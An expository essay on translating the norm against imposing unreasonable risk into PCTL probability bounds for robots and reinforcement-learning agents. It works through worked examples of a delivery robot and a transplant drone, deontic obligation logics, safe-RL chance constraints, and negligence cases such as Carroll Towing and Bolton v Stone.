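# Risk-imposition norms and probability thresholds in temporal logic

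## The rule, the logic and the proposed translation

"Do not impose unreasonable risk on others" is a risk-imposition norm, a rule about when one party may expose another to a chance of harm. Courts apply a version of it in negligence cases, where a person who failed to take reasonable care must pay for the resulting injury. Product-safety regulators apply it when they order the recall of a heater that catches fire too often. People also apply it outside the law, for instance when they blame a driver for overtaking on a blind bend even though nothing was coming the other way.

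The norm contains no number, but engineers who want an artificial agent to follow it usually need one. They can supply it in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements such as "from this state, the probability that harm ever occurs is at most 0.001". Such a statement is a probability bound, and its number is the threshold. Whether the norm is merely a bound of this kind depends on what the bound means, and its meaning is narrower than the word "risk" suggests. Placani and Broadhead observe in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that in everyday speech a risk is something undesirable that may or may not happen. Specialists use the word for several quantities, including the probability of the unwanted event and its statistical expectation, which is probability multiplied by severity. A PCTL bound limits only the probability, so if a modeller labels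 both bruises and deaths "injury", the bound does not distinguish between them.

### Chains, choices and policies

A PCTL formula is true or false of a model, so the model has to come first. The simplest kind is a Markov chain. It has a set of states, a starting state and, for each pair of states, a fixed probability of moving from one to the other in a single step. The probabilities of the moves out of any state add up to 1. Labels attach facts such as "injury" or "delivered" to states. A path is one possible complete course of events: an endless sequence of states in which every step has a probability above zero. (A process that stops gets a final state that leads only back to itself.)

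A single infinite path usually has probability zero, just as any particular infinite sequence of coin tosses does, so the theory assigns probabilities to sets of paths. The probability of the set of all paths that begin with a given finite sequence of steps is the product of those steps' probabilities. These values determine the probability of every other set used in the logic.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give a chain small enough to check by hand. State 0 always leads to state 1. From state 1 the system returns to state 0 with probability 0.7 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.3. From state 2 it returns to state 0 or stays put, with probability 0.5 each. The paths that begin 0, 1, 2, 0 have probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of ever reaching state 2 is the sum over the number of failed attempts,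 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 0.3 + …, which is exactly 1. A path that alternates between states 0 and 1 forever, never reaching state 2, is still a valid path, but it has probability zero.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice to a Markov chain. In each state, an agent chooses among the available actions, and each action fixes the probabilities of the next state. In another example from Forejt and colleagues, a system has to complete a task. It can use a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start, or a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails outright.

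The model doesn't specify which procedure the system will use, so the probability of failure is not yet determined. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. In its most general form, it can depend on the whole history and can include randomisation. (Forejt and colleagues use the word "adversary"; other writers prefer "strategy" or "scheduler".) Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which every relevant set of paths has a probability. The probability of ever failing is 0 under the policy "always safe" and 0.5, the maximum for any policy, under "risky at the first opportunity". A policy that picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt, and the safe one ever after, fails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

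So an event in an MDP has no defined probability until a policy resolves the choices. Before then, it has only a minimum and a maximum probability, here 0 and 0.5. Makarova and Abbas (2025) also note that the probability is undefined without a policy in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they use PCTL to state the duties of learning agents.

### The grammar of PCTL

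Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published the logic in 1994 to express requirements that combine reliability and deadlines, for example that a system answers a request within two seconds in at least 98% of cases. They interpreted their formulas over Markov chains. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) extended the method to systems with choices. Hans Hansson is not the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) and whose views on the ethics of risk are discussed below.

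In the version that Forejt and colleagues use, the whole grammar fits on two lines:

```
state formulas:  φ ::= true | c | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p [ψ]
path formulas:   ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ
```

Here c is a label, ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not", ⋈ is ≤, <, > or ≥, p is a number from 0 to 1, and k is a number of steps.

A state formula is true or false at a state, and a path formula is true or false of an entire course of events. `X φ` is true of a path if φ holds at the next state. `φ₁ U φ₂` ("until") is true if φ₂ holds at some point and φ₁ holds at every state before it, and `U≤k` adds that φ₂ must hold within k steps. Safety requirements mostly use two abbreviations. `F φ`, short for `true U φ`, means that φ holds sooner or later, and `G φ` means that φ always holds. Both have versions with a step limit, which sets the bound's horizon, the period within which harm counts towards the bound. A plain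 `F` has no horizon, so harm counts however late it occurs.

The operator P links the two kinds of formula. `P≤p [ψ]` is true at a state of a Markov chain if the set of paths that start there and satisfy ψ has probability at most p, and false otherwise. In an MDP, the bound must hold under every policy, so a model checker computes the maximum probability for an upper bound and the minimum for a lower one.

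A path formula cannot stand alone in PCTL. `F injury` is a description of some futures, and it becomes a claim about the present only inside a P. Since P turns a path formula into a state formula, though, the result can go back inside another path formula. Forejt and colleagues give this specimen:

`¬oper → P≥1 [F (P>0.99 [G≤100 oper])]`

If the system is not operational, then with probability 1 it reaches a state from which it has a greater than 0.99 probability of staying operational for 100 time units. The inner P is evaluated at that later state. The simplest safety bounds do not nest one P inside another.

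### A robot at a footpath

Consider a delivery robot that has to get past a busy footpath. It has three options.

| Option | Probability of injuring someone, per trip | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross fast | 0.002 | 10 minutes |
| Cross slowly | 0.0005 | 12 minutes |
| Take a detour | 0.0001 | 30 minutes |

As an MDP this needs a starting state, "kerb", with three actions, and two final states, "injury" and "delivered". For simplicity a trip ends in one or the other. The bound "injury with probability at most 0.001" becomes

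`P≤0.001 [F injury]`

or, equivalently, `P≥0.999 [G ¬injury]`: with probability at least 0.999, no injury ever occurs.

Now fix the policy "cross slowly" and compute the chain by hand. Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching injury from state s. From the injury state it is 1, since the injury has already happened. From "delivered" it is 0, since that state leads only to itself. From the kerb the robot moves to "injury" with probability 0.0005 and to "delivered" with probability 0.9995, so

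x(kerb) = 0.0005 × 1 + 0.9995 × 0 = 0.0005.

The result for the slow crossing is below 0.001, so the formula holds at the kerb. The same sum gives 0.0001 for the detour, which also passes, and 0.002 for the fast crossing, which fails because it is twice the threshold. Makarova and Abbas would call the slow crossing and the detour feasible policies, but not the fast crossing.

The formula does not rank the two options that pass. The detour takes 18 minutes longer per trip than the slow crossing and lowers the probability of injury by 0.0004. Over ten thousand trips, it would use 3,000 more hours of robot time and prevent four injuries on average. A person applying the norm might well think that this trade-off decides whether the slow crossing is reasonable, but the bound does not take time into account.

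At the kerb, the robot's probability of injury ranges from 0.0001 to 0.002, depending on the policy. `P≤0.001 [F injury]` is therefore false, because one available policy breaks the bound. `P>0.001 [F injury]` is also false, because other policies stay below the threshold. To check whether the robot has any compliant option, the engineer has to write `¬P>0.001 [F injury]`, which means "not every policy exceeds 0.001" and is true here. Checking the original bound on the full MDP shows whether the robot could break the rule, but the engineer has to check the policy it actually runs to find out whether it does.

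Now suppose the robot follows a randomised policy, crossing fast with probability one third and slowly otherwise. Its probability of injury is 1/3 × 0.002 + 2/3 × 0.0005, which is exactly 0.001, so the policy satisfies the bound. It takes 11 minutes and 20 seconds on average, and no policy that satisfies the bound is quicker. A robot that minimised delivery time under this constraint would therefore choose this policy, and on a third of its trips it would cross fast, which the bound rules out as a fixed policy. It would be odd to tell a pedestrian hit on one of those trips that the crossing was acceptable because the robot had chosen it at random. Makarova and Abbas avoid the problem by considering only policies that pick one definite action in each state. That restriction is sensible, but the formula does not require it.

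### How much could the bound replace?

Reduction is the claim that the norm is just the bound, so conduct is permissible exactly when the bound holds. This claim has stronger and weaker versions.

The boldest version uses a single threshold p for every act, so that an act is permissible if and only if `P≤p [F harm]` is true when the agent performs it. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, calls a similar principle in moral philosophy the High Risk Thesis: everyone holds a right against other people's actions whenever the chance that those actions will harm them is above some threshold t. Unlike the robot's formula, where `F injury` covers injury to anybody, the thesis concerns the risk to a given person, and it counts only harm that results from the act. Smith notes that a neighbour runs some risk of dying in a fire whether or not anyone next door makes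 toast, and the toast-maker is responsible only for fires that the toast causes. PCTL has no operator for "as a result of", so the modeller has to build causation into the label by applying "injury" only to injuries that the robot brings about.

A more modest version allows a different threshold for each context, such as one for footpaths and another for operating theatres. *Risk Ethics* contains a similar idea, a separate probability limit for each duty or right. This version is much easier to defend, but if every act counts as its own context, the claim can never fail, because a threshold of 1 fits each permissible act and a threshold just below the actual risk fits each forbidden one. The claim has content only if the contexts are described independently of the verdicts. It can then be tested by checking that, within one context, no permissible option is riskier than a forbidden one. Suppose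 people judge that the robot may cross slowly or take the detour but may not cross fast. Those judgements pass the test, but they fit any threshold from 0.0005 up to, but not including, 0.002, so they do not single out 0.001.

The weakest version makes the bound necessary but not sufficient for permissibility. An act that breaks the bound is impermissible, but one that satisfies it may still be wrong for some other reason. Strictly, this version drops the "exactly when" from the definition of reduction and keeps only an upper limit on risk.

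One of Smith's cases shows why somebody might retreat that far. Someone puts a single bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The probability of killing him is 1 in 600,000, which is within a threshold of 1 in 500,000. Yet Smith points out that no amount of amusement could justify the act, that a bystander could use force to prevent it, and that punishment would be legitimate. The case counts against any version on which staying under the threshold is enough. A defender of context thresholds can reply that shooting at people is a context of its own, with a threshold near zero, but this brings back the worry about peeking at the verdicts. The case doesn't affect the ceiling version, which doesn't imply that low-risk acts are permissible. To refute that version, a critic needs a permissible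 act that is above the threshold. Its defender has to name a threshold below 1, because every act satisfies a ceiling of 1.

### The appeal of zero

Makarova and Abbas grant that a particular threshold can look arbitrary, since it could have been slightly higher or lower. They answer that in engineering such numbers often come from the failure rates of components and from a wider argument about what is acceptable in a given use. That explains how a design team arrives at 0.001, but not why a pedestrian should accept it. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk*, had a more basic objection to probability limits on rights. Moral tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Since it sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, it is hard to see why there should be a minimum probability for harms that are not.

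A threshold of zero, written `P≤0 [F injury]`, rules out ordinary activities, although it seems to be the only threshold that needs no such defence. All three of the robot's options fail it. So does the person making toast in Smith's example, because pressing down the lever carries a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour, and so does anyone who drives through a town where other people live. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concludes that a right this strict would make human society impossible. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, likewise finds its consequences entirely implausible, because people's actions constantly carry risks for others.

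The ban also creates a technical problem for an agent that has to choose among uncertain options. In a finite model, the probability of ever reaching injury is zero only when no sequence of possible steps leads there, so the sizes of the probabilities don't affect whether an option satisfies the ban. Crossing fast, with an injury probability of 0.002, and taking the detour, with 0.0001, both break it, so the ban gives the robot no reason to prefer the detour. Parking the robot permanently might satisfy the formula, provided that nobody can trip over it. When every option breaks the ban, no feasible policy exists and the rule offers no guidance.

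A modeller can also make the probability of injury zero by leaving the arrow to "injury" out of the model, on the ground that the event is too unlikely to matter. People constantly have to simplify like this, but Sven Ove Hansson describes how quickly they abandon the simplification when the stakes rise. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver may say that they know it is empty. If another person then points it at their head and asks whether to pull the trigger, they can reasonably say no. The small probability was there all along, but a model without the arrow omits it.

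One way to keep the threshold at zero is to allow some acts that exceed it. McCarthy, whose argument Smith discusses, holds that imposing any risk, however small, infringes a right, but that the infringement is permissible when the reasons for the act sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder. His model case is taking someone's medicine without asking in order to save a life. Smith replies that rights count for very little if a wish for toast can outweigh them. On McCarthy's view, whether the robot may cross depends on weighing the reasons against the burden, which `P≤0 [F injury]` does not represent.

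## Probability bounds as obligations for learning agents

A PCTL bound describes behaviour but does not by itself impose a duty. If the delivery robot violates `P≤0.001 [F injury]`, that alone does not settle whether it has done wrong. Deontic logics, the logics of obligation and permission, use an "ought" operator to distinguish duties from descriptions of behaviour. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) puts PCTL formulas inside such an operator to state the duties of reinforcement learning agents, which learn a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards.

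They worried that a reward function can settle moral questions without anyone noticing. They imagined a self-driving car that is permitted to put others at risk to reduce the risk for its passengers. Other drivers and the car's designer would want to know about that permission, but it is hard to spot in a table of rewards and probabilities.

### Obligation as what the best actions guarantee

In the logic Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), "utilitarian" refers only to the number that the model assigns to each path, usually the total reward along it. The logic does not commit its users to an ethical theory. The model is an MDP unrolled into a tree that branches at every visit to a state. Taking an action rules out some paths, so EAU represents an action as the set of paths that remain possible.

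`[α cstit: A]` means "agent α sees to it that A" (hence "stit"; the c stands for the logician Brian Chellas). It holds if A is true on every path that α's action leaves open. `⊗[α cstit: A]` means "α ought to see to it that A", and holds if every optimal action guarantees A. An action is optimal if no other has a higher expected value, assuming the agent chooses as well as possible later.

A robot that crosses the footpath slowly sees to it that the probability of injury is at most 0.001, but it does not see to it that nobody gets hurt, because some of the remaining paths contain an injury. With PCTL inside the operator, the robot's duty can be to limit a probability that it can control.

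Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrate the definitions with a small tree. The agent can take a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 5, which is worth 7.5, or move to a second choice between a certain 7 and a gamble worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, so moving there is worth 7. The first gamble is optimal, so the agent ought to bring about any fact that holds on both of its paths. The agent has no obligation to bring about a fact that holds only on the path worth 10, but it ought to see to it that this fact has a probability of at least 0.5.

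If the certain 7 were 10 instead, moving to the second choice would be the best first step, but that step alone would guarantee very little, since the agent could still choose badly afterwards. An "ought" based only on the current action therefore doesn't account for the certain 10. The 2024 paper adds a strategic version, `⊗[α s-stit: A]`, which holds if every optimal policy guarantees A. It suits learning agents, which normally follow one policy throughout.

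Whether these obligations are morally acceptable depends on the reward they are derived from. Suppose the footpath robot's reward depends only on travel time. Its only optimal policy is to cross fast, with an injury probability of 0.002, so by the definition it ought to see to it that the probability of injury is *at least* 0.002. Nobody would accept that as a moral duty, though it is useful to the designer as a diagnosis of what the reward will make the robot do. The norm "do not impose unreasonable risk", however, applies to the robot whatever its reward is.

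### Checking the obligation

To find out whether an agent has a strategic obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use three steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy by value iteration, which updates an estimate of each state's value until the estimates settle.
2. Delete every transition that belongs to an action the policy does not take. What remains is a Markov chain.
3. Check the PCTL formula on that chain with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. If it is true, the agent has the obligation.

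For the robot that counts only minutes, step 2 deletes the slow crossing and the detour, and step 3 shows that 0.002 exceeds 0.001. The method also works on much larger models. A check on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, took between 21 and 25 seconds. The definition requires every optimal policy to satisfy the formula, but the program breaks ties and checks only one, so if a safe policy and a dangerous one tied for best, the result would depend on the tie-breaking rule. The paper notes that the program could be changed to check every optimal policy.

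The "ought" operator can also express duties that arise when another duty is violated, whereas a probability bound alone is false once an agent breaks it. For example, if a care robot ought to keep the medicine cabinet full and the cabinet is not full, the robot ought to place an order. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas verify a rule of this kind by forcing the agent into the violation and then checking whether the second obligation holds.

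When a check fails, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy directly rather than adjusting the reward in the hope of getting a better one, because they regard the ethical obligation as non-negotiable. The bound is then a constraint imposed from outside the reward, and the repair algorithm uses only the PCTL formula within the "ought".

### The drone and the playground

*Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024) uses the test case of a drone that has to carry a heart for transplant across a small grid city in high wind. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 in every other cell. In each cell it can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. The quickest route almost always takes the drone into a children's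 playground, an undesirable place for biohazardous cargo.

The obligation is

`⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75 [G ¬playground]]`

so the drone ought to ensure that it never enters the playground, with probability at least 0.75. Because of the wind, no policy can do better than 0.998. Meeting the obligation pushes the drone towards a route that is almost twice as long even in the best case.

A policy consists of 64 numbers, the probabilities of four actions in each of 16 cells. The researchers can compute two gradients for any policy, the directions of change that most increase the probability of avoiding the playground and the expected utility. They tried following the average of the two gradients, and then tried following the probability gradient when that probability was below 0.75 and the utility gradient otherwise. They also searched the straight line between the safest policy and the most rewarding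 one.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | near 0 | 142 |
| Safest | 0.998 | about 110 |
| Average of the gradients | almost 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradients | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

The line search found no policy better than the safest one. Alternating gradients performed best, but the probability ends up oscillating around the threshold, so some of the resulting policies fall slightly short of the obligation. The designer therefore has to stop at a policy that meets it.

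### Using up the allowance

The winning drone enters the playground on about a quarter of its trips. Wind accounts for little of this, since the safest policy enters on only 0.2% of trips. The designers' threshold permitted about 125 times the necessary risk, and the optimiser used all of it to raise utility by less than a tenth.

If the most rewarding policy breaks the bound and the agent can randomise between policies, the best policy that satisfies the bound meets it exactly. This result is therefore not specific to the gradient method. Suppose a policy satisfied the bound with room to spare. The drone could follow the most rewarding policy instead on a small, randomly chosen fraction of trips. Its average utility would rise, and if the fraction were small enough, the bound would still hold, so the original policy was not the best one available.

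If the drone follows the safest policy on three trips out of four and the unconstrained policy on the fourth, its figures give a probability of about 0.75 and a utility of about 118. This is nearly what the gradient search achieved, but the drone almost certainly heads into the playground on every fourth trip. The footpath robot that crossed fast on a third of its trips was doing the same thing.

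Some engineers regard this as the purpose of a threshold. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) say that allowing violations up to the threshold allows better performance on the objective. It also lets them handle systems that no policy can make perfectly safe. That is a fair reason to have a threshold above zero, but it fits poorly with the risk-imposition norm. A person applying the norm would ask whether ten points of utility justify the extra danger to the children, but the optimiser does not make that comparison once the bound holds. A designer who sets the bound at 0.75 should expect that to be the actual rate, and should choose a number that would be acceptable as such.

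In an older approach, described in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), the agent maximises the probability of obeying its norms, so it has no permitted level of risk to use up. If it cannot obey them all, it may temporarily suspend a norm, with a penalty that depends on the norm's weight. Their simulated vacuum cleaner has a weight of 1 for keeping rooms clean, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not injuring humans. An agent whose only norm was to avoid the playground would do so with probability 0.998, however long the delay. The designer doesn't have to choose a threshold, but does have to choose weights when there are several norms.

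### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas look for the most rewarding policy that satisfies a bound of the form `P≥λ [φ₁ U φ₂]`, where λ is the threshold. As they consider only policies with one definite action per state, they can change the policy one state at a time:

1. Start from any policy that satisfies the bound. The maximum probability over all policies shows whether one exists.
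2. Pick a state. Under the current policy, compute the expected utility and the probability of satisfying the path formula from each state.
3. For each action available in the chosen state, compute the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
4. Discard the actions for which this probability is below λ. (If the formula is already out of reach from this state, keep them all.)
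5. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest expected utility, and switch to it if it beats the current action.
6. Go on to the next state, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

In the smallest example, the states s0 to s3 carry rewards of 5, 10, 7 and 3, and the agent must eventually reach s3 with probability at least 0.4. The starting policy does so with probability 0.44 and has a value of 69.98. Changing the action in s1 raises the value to 70.39 and leaves the probability unchanged. Changing the action in s2 then raises the value to 71.05 and the probability to 1. An exhaustive search confirms that no policy that satisfies the bound has a higher value. The bound allows the agent to miss s3 60% of the time, but the agent always reaches it because missing it would not increase the value. When the formula instead requires the agent to reach s2 before s3 with probability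 at least 0.56, the best policy does so with probability exactly 0.56.

Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the procedure ends at a policy that satisfies the bound and that no single permitted switch can improve. The proof assumes that step 4 preserves the bound, which is not always true. Suppose a robot breaks down immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise reaches a junction. One action there leads to the goal for certain, and a higher-reward action leads to it with probability 0.6. If λ is 0.5, the first action just satisfies the bound, measured from the start. Step 4 also permits the second action, because the probability of reaching the goal from the junction is still above 0.5, but after the switch the probability from the start is only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which violates the bound. A simple fix is to recompute the probability from the start before accepting a switch.

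Makarova and Abbas themselves report the other weakness, which is that the procedure can stop at a poor policy that no single switch improves. On a six-state grid with a bound of 0.3, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best policy within the bound was worth 78.71. Occasional random switches help it escape such policies, but for a harder formula that included a hazard to avoid, even the best setting found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs.

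### Where the threshold comes from

As mentioned earlier, Makarova and Abbas justify choosing a bound of 0.5 rather than 0.51 by appealing to component failure rates and a wider argument about acceptable use, which engineers call an assurance case. For the drone, a study of the wind and the motors would reveal the limit of 0.998 and rule out a threshold of 0.999. Choosing between 0.75 and 0.99 would require the wider argument, because the drone can achieve both. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas picked 0.75 for the experiment, and say that in practice the number should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk that stakeholders are willing to accept. The threshold would then depend heavily on who counts as a stakeholder, because the hospital gains from the quicker route while the children bear the risk.

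Makarova and Abbas explain why it is circular to derive the threshold from a utility function, which is where obligations come from in EAU. Their agent has an explicit reward for its mission and, in theory, an implicit second reward, defined so that the agent meets its obligation exactly when it acts optimally for that reward. Nobody has written the second reward down. Researchers have proved that for some requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes single paths without probabilities, no such reward can be defined on individual states. Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of PCTL. If so, the values have to be attached to whole paths, and somebody has to decide which paths deserve high ones. Stating that decision takes a logical formula for the obligation, which the utility function was supposed to produce.

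Thresholds pose a more basic obstacle, because no assignment of values to paths can make the optimal policies exactly those that avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. Suppose one did, and that a biased coin tossed before each trip chooses between the safest policy and the unconstrained one. Every mixture that gives the safest policy a share between 76% and 100% satisfies the bound, so all of these mixtures are optimal and have the same expected value. But expected value changes at a constant rate as the share changes, so if it is the same throughout that range, it is the same all the way down to 0%. The unconstrained policy, which nearly always enters the playground, is then optimal too, which contradicts the assumption. A utility that rewards only avoidance produces a duty to reach 0.998, and one that trades avoidance against delay may favour a particular route. Neither makes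 0.75 the line between right and wrong, so the designer has to set that threshold separately from the utility.

### Chance constraints and expected costs

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning work on nearly the same problem, mostly without using the word "ought". Their usual model is the constrained MDP, which *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) defines as an MDP with an added cost function and a limit. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost within the limit. A chance constraint instead caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. With a horizon of T steps and a cap of δ, it is the PCTL bound `P≤δ [F≤T unsafe]`.

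A limit on expected cost and a chance constraint can give different results. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, and compare a robot that has a 1% chance of spending ten steps in danger with one that has a 10% chance of spending a single step there. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, but a 5% chance constraint allows the first robot and rejects the second. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show that if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so is the probability of having any, but that the converse fails. The first robot is a counterexample to the converse, because it satisfies the 5% chance constraint but its expected cost of 0.1 exceeds 0.05.

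Majumdar and colleagues go too far when they say that a probability constraint cannot take the form of an additive cost at all. If a model records whether a violation has already happened, it can assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later one, and the expected total cost is then exactly the probability of a violation. In the footpath model, a trip ends at the first injury, so the expected total equals the probability even without that record.

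For a risk-imposition norm, the cost version has one clear advantage because it can give a death more weight than a bruise. Unlike PCTL bounds, however, it often discounts later harms. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an injury at step 100 counts for about 37% of an immediate one, which is hard to justify to the victim.

Practical considerations can also determine which kind of constraint is used in training. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to dodge obstacles. They set out to handle chance constraints, but used an expected-cost constraint in the experiments because the probability version tended to stall learning. They suspect that its signal is too sparse, because each episode counts as safe or unsafe as a whole, which gives little information about what to change.

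Majumdar and colleagues keep the chance constraint and guarantee it with a barrier function, which assigns a number to each state. If the number is at most η at the start, at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν. With η = 1, c = 0.01, T = 100 and ν = 40, that gives 5%. The guarantee can be very loose. For a simulated four-legged robot, the method guaranteed only a 0.729 probability of staying safe, although the trained policy's average safety cost in testing was zero.

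## Why one threshold does not fit every context

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the threshold of 0.75 for one drone, one cargo and one playground. The norm "Do not impose unreasonable risk on others" applies to every errand, so a single threshold could replace it only if that threshold worked for all of them. Judges in negligence cases have had to decide which risks are unreasonable since the nineteenth century. The leading cases contain no such number, and the judges' reasoning explains why.

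### The empty barge

On 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted their mooring lines badly. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon. The *Anna C* dumped its cargo of flour and sank.

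In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was away. Earlier courts had disagreed about absent bargees, and Judge Learned Hand concluded that there could be no general rule. The owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under the Hand formula, the owner is liable if B is less than P × L.

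Hand put no figures into his formula. He said that the danger grows when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbour where tugs keep moving the barges about, but also that the barge must not be the bargee's prison. He held only that, in the short days of January and at the height of wartime traffic, it was fair to require a bargee to be on board during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. The bargee in this case had made up his excuse. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking, but none of the damage from the collision, which a bargee could not have prevented.

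Dividing both sides of the formula by L gives a threshold, B/L, and the owner is liable when P exceeds it. If a precaution costs 100 and the harm would cost 10,000, the threshold is 0.01. If the harm would cost 1,000,000, the threshold is 0.0001, and if the precaution is free, the threshold is zero. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the comparison is between a precaution's cost and the resulting reduction in expected harm (Pandya, 2025, *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*).

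The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law for judges and lawyers, lists the same variables without the algebra. Under section 3, reproduced in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, part of an online casebook, a person is negligent if they fail to exercise reasonable care "under all the circumstances". The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. A PCTL bound on injury includes only the first of these. Simons (2001), in *The Hand Formula in the Draft "Restatement (Third) of Torts"*, explains that the list fits the typical case, and that other considerations, such as an emergency or the actor's disability, can supplement or partly override it.

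### A cricket ball and an oil spill

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. It struck Miss Stone, who was standing in a quiet residential road about 100 yards away. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid accepted that the accident was foreseeable, but thought the risk so small that a reasonable person concerned with safety would have been right to do nothing about it. He added that the case was close to the borderline.

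Fifteen years later, Lord Reid delivered the Privy Council's judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an appeal from Australia. The engineers of the *Wagon Mound* had carelessly let a lot of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, then resumed it after being advised that it was safe. Oil of this kind is extremely hard to ignite in the open, but two days after the spill it caught fire, probably because a drop of hot metal landed on something flammable floating in it. The fire badly damaged both ships.

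The trial judge had found that the ship's officers would have considered a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and had rejected the negligence claim. The Privy Council reversed him on negligence. A reasonable person neglects a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of eliminating it, and the engineers had no such reason. The spill was an offence and wasted valuable oil, so stopping it would have saved money. In the Hand formula, B was below zero, which makes any real risk of fire too high. The judges therefore didn't need to estimate the probability of a fire. According to the judgment, a mathematician could have calculated that an accident like Miss Stone's would happen only once in several thousand years. Ignoring even a risk that small might be negligent if somebody could remove it for nothing.

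More recent judges have continued to look at all three variables. In August 2014 a cricket ball hit Phoebe Lewis in the eye as she walked along a path in Battersea Park in London. A trial judge awarded her almost £17,000 because the council had put up no warning signs. The High Court overturned the award in *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020). The park has at least ten million visits a year, its cricket pitches had 317 bookings in the year of the accident, and a parks officer who had worked for the council since 1989 knew of no similar injury in the borough. The High Court judge treated this evidence as relevant, but said that a clean record alone was not enough to clear the council. He also reasoned that walkers could plainly see grown men playing cricket, so a sign would have added nothing.

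### Lunch and blood

A single threshold fails for the delivery robot because delay costs far more on some trips than on others. Suppose an injury costs 1,000,000, in any currency. Delay costs 2.5 a minute when the robot carries somebody's lunch and 5,000 a minute when it carries blood for a bleeding patient. The expected cost of a trip is the probability of injury times 1,000,000, plus the cost of the time it takes.

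| Option | Probability of injury | Expected injury cost | Total with lunch | Total with blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross fast (10 minutes) | 0.002 | 2,000 | 2,025 | 52,000 |
| Cross slowly (12 minutes) | 0.0005 | 500 | 530 | 60,500 |
| Take the detour (30 minutes) | 0.0001 | 100 | 175 | 150,100 |

With lunch on board, the detour has the lowest total of delay and expected harm. Compared with the slow crossing, it adds 45 in delay and prevents 400 in expected harm, so the slow crossing is negligent by the Hand formula. With blood on board, the fast crossing has the lowest total. Slowing down would prevent 1,500 in expected harm to pedestrians but impose a loss of 10,000 on the patient.

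No single threshold p makes `P≤p [F injury]` give both verdicts, because p must be below 0.0005 to forbid the slow crossing for lunch and at least 0.002 to allow the fast crossing for blood.

The exact price of an injury makes little difference. At any price between 112,500 and 225 million, the detour is cheapest for the lunch trip and one of the two crossings is cheapest for the blood trip. Allowing either crossing takes a threshold of at least 0.0005, so the blood trip needs a threshold at least that high, while the lunch trip needs a lower one.

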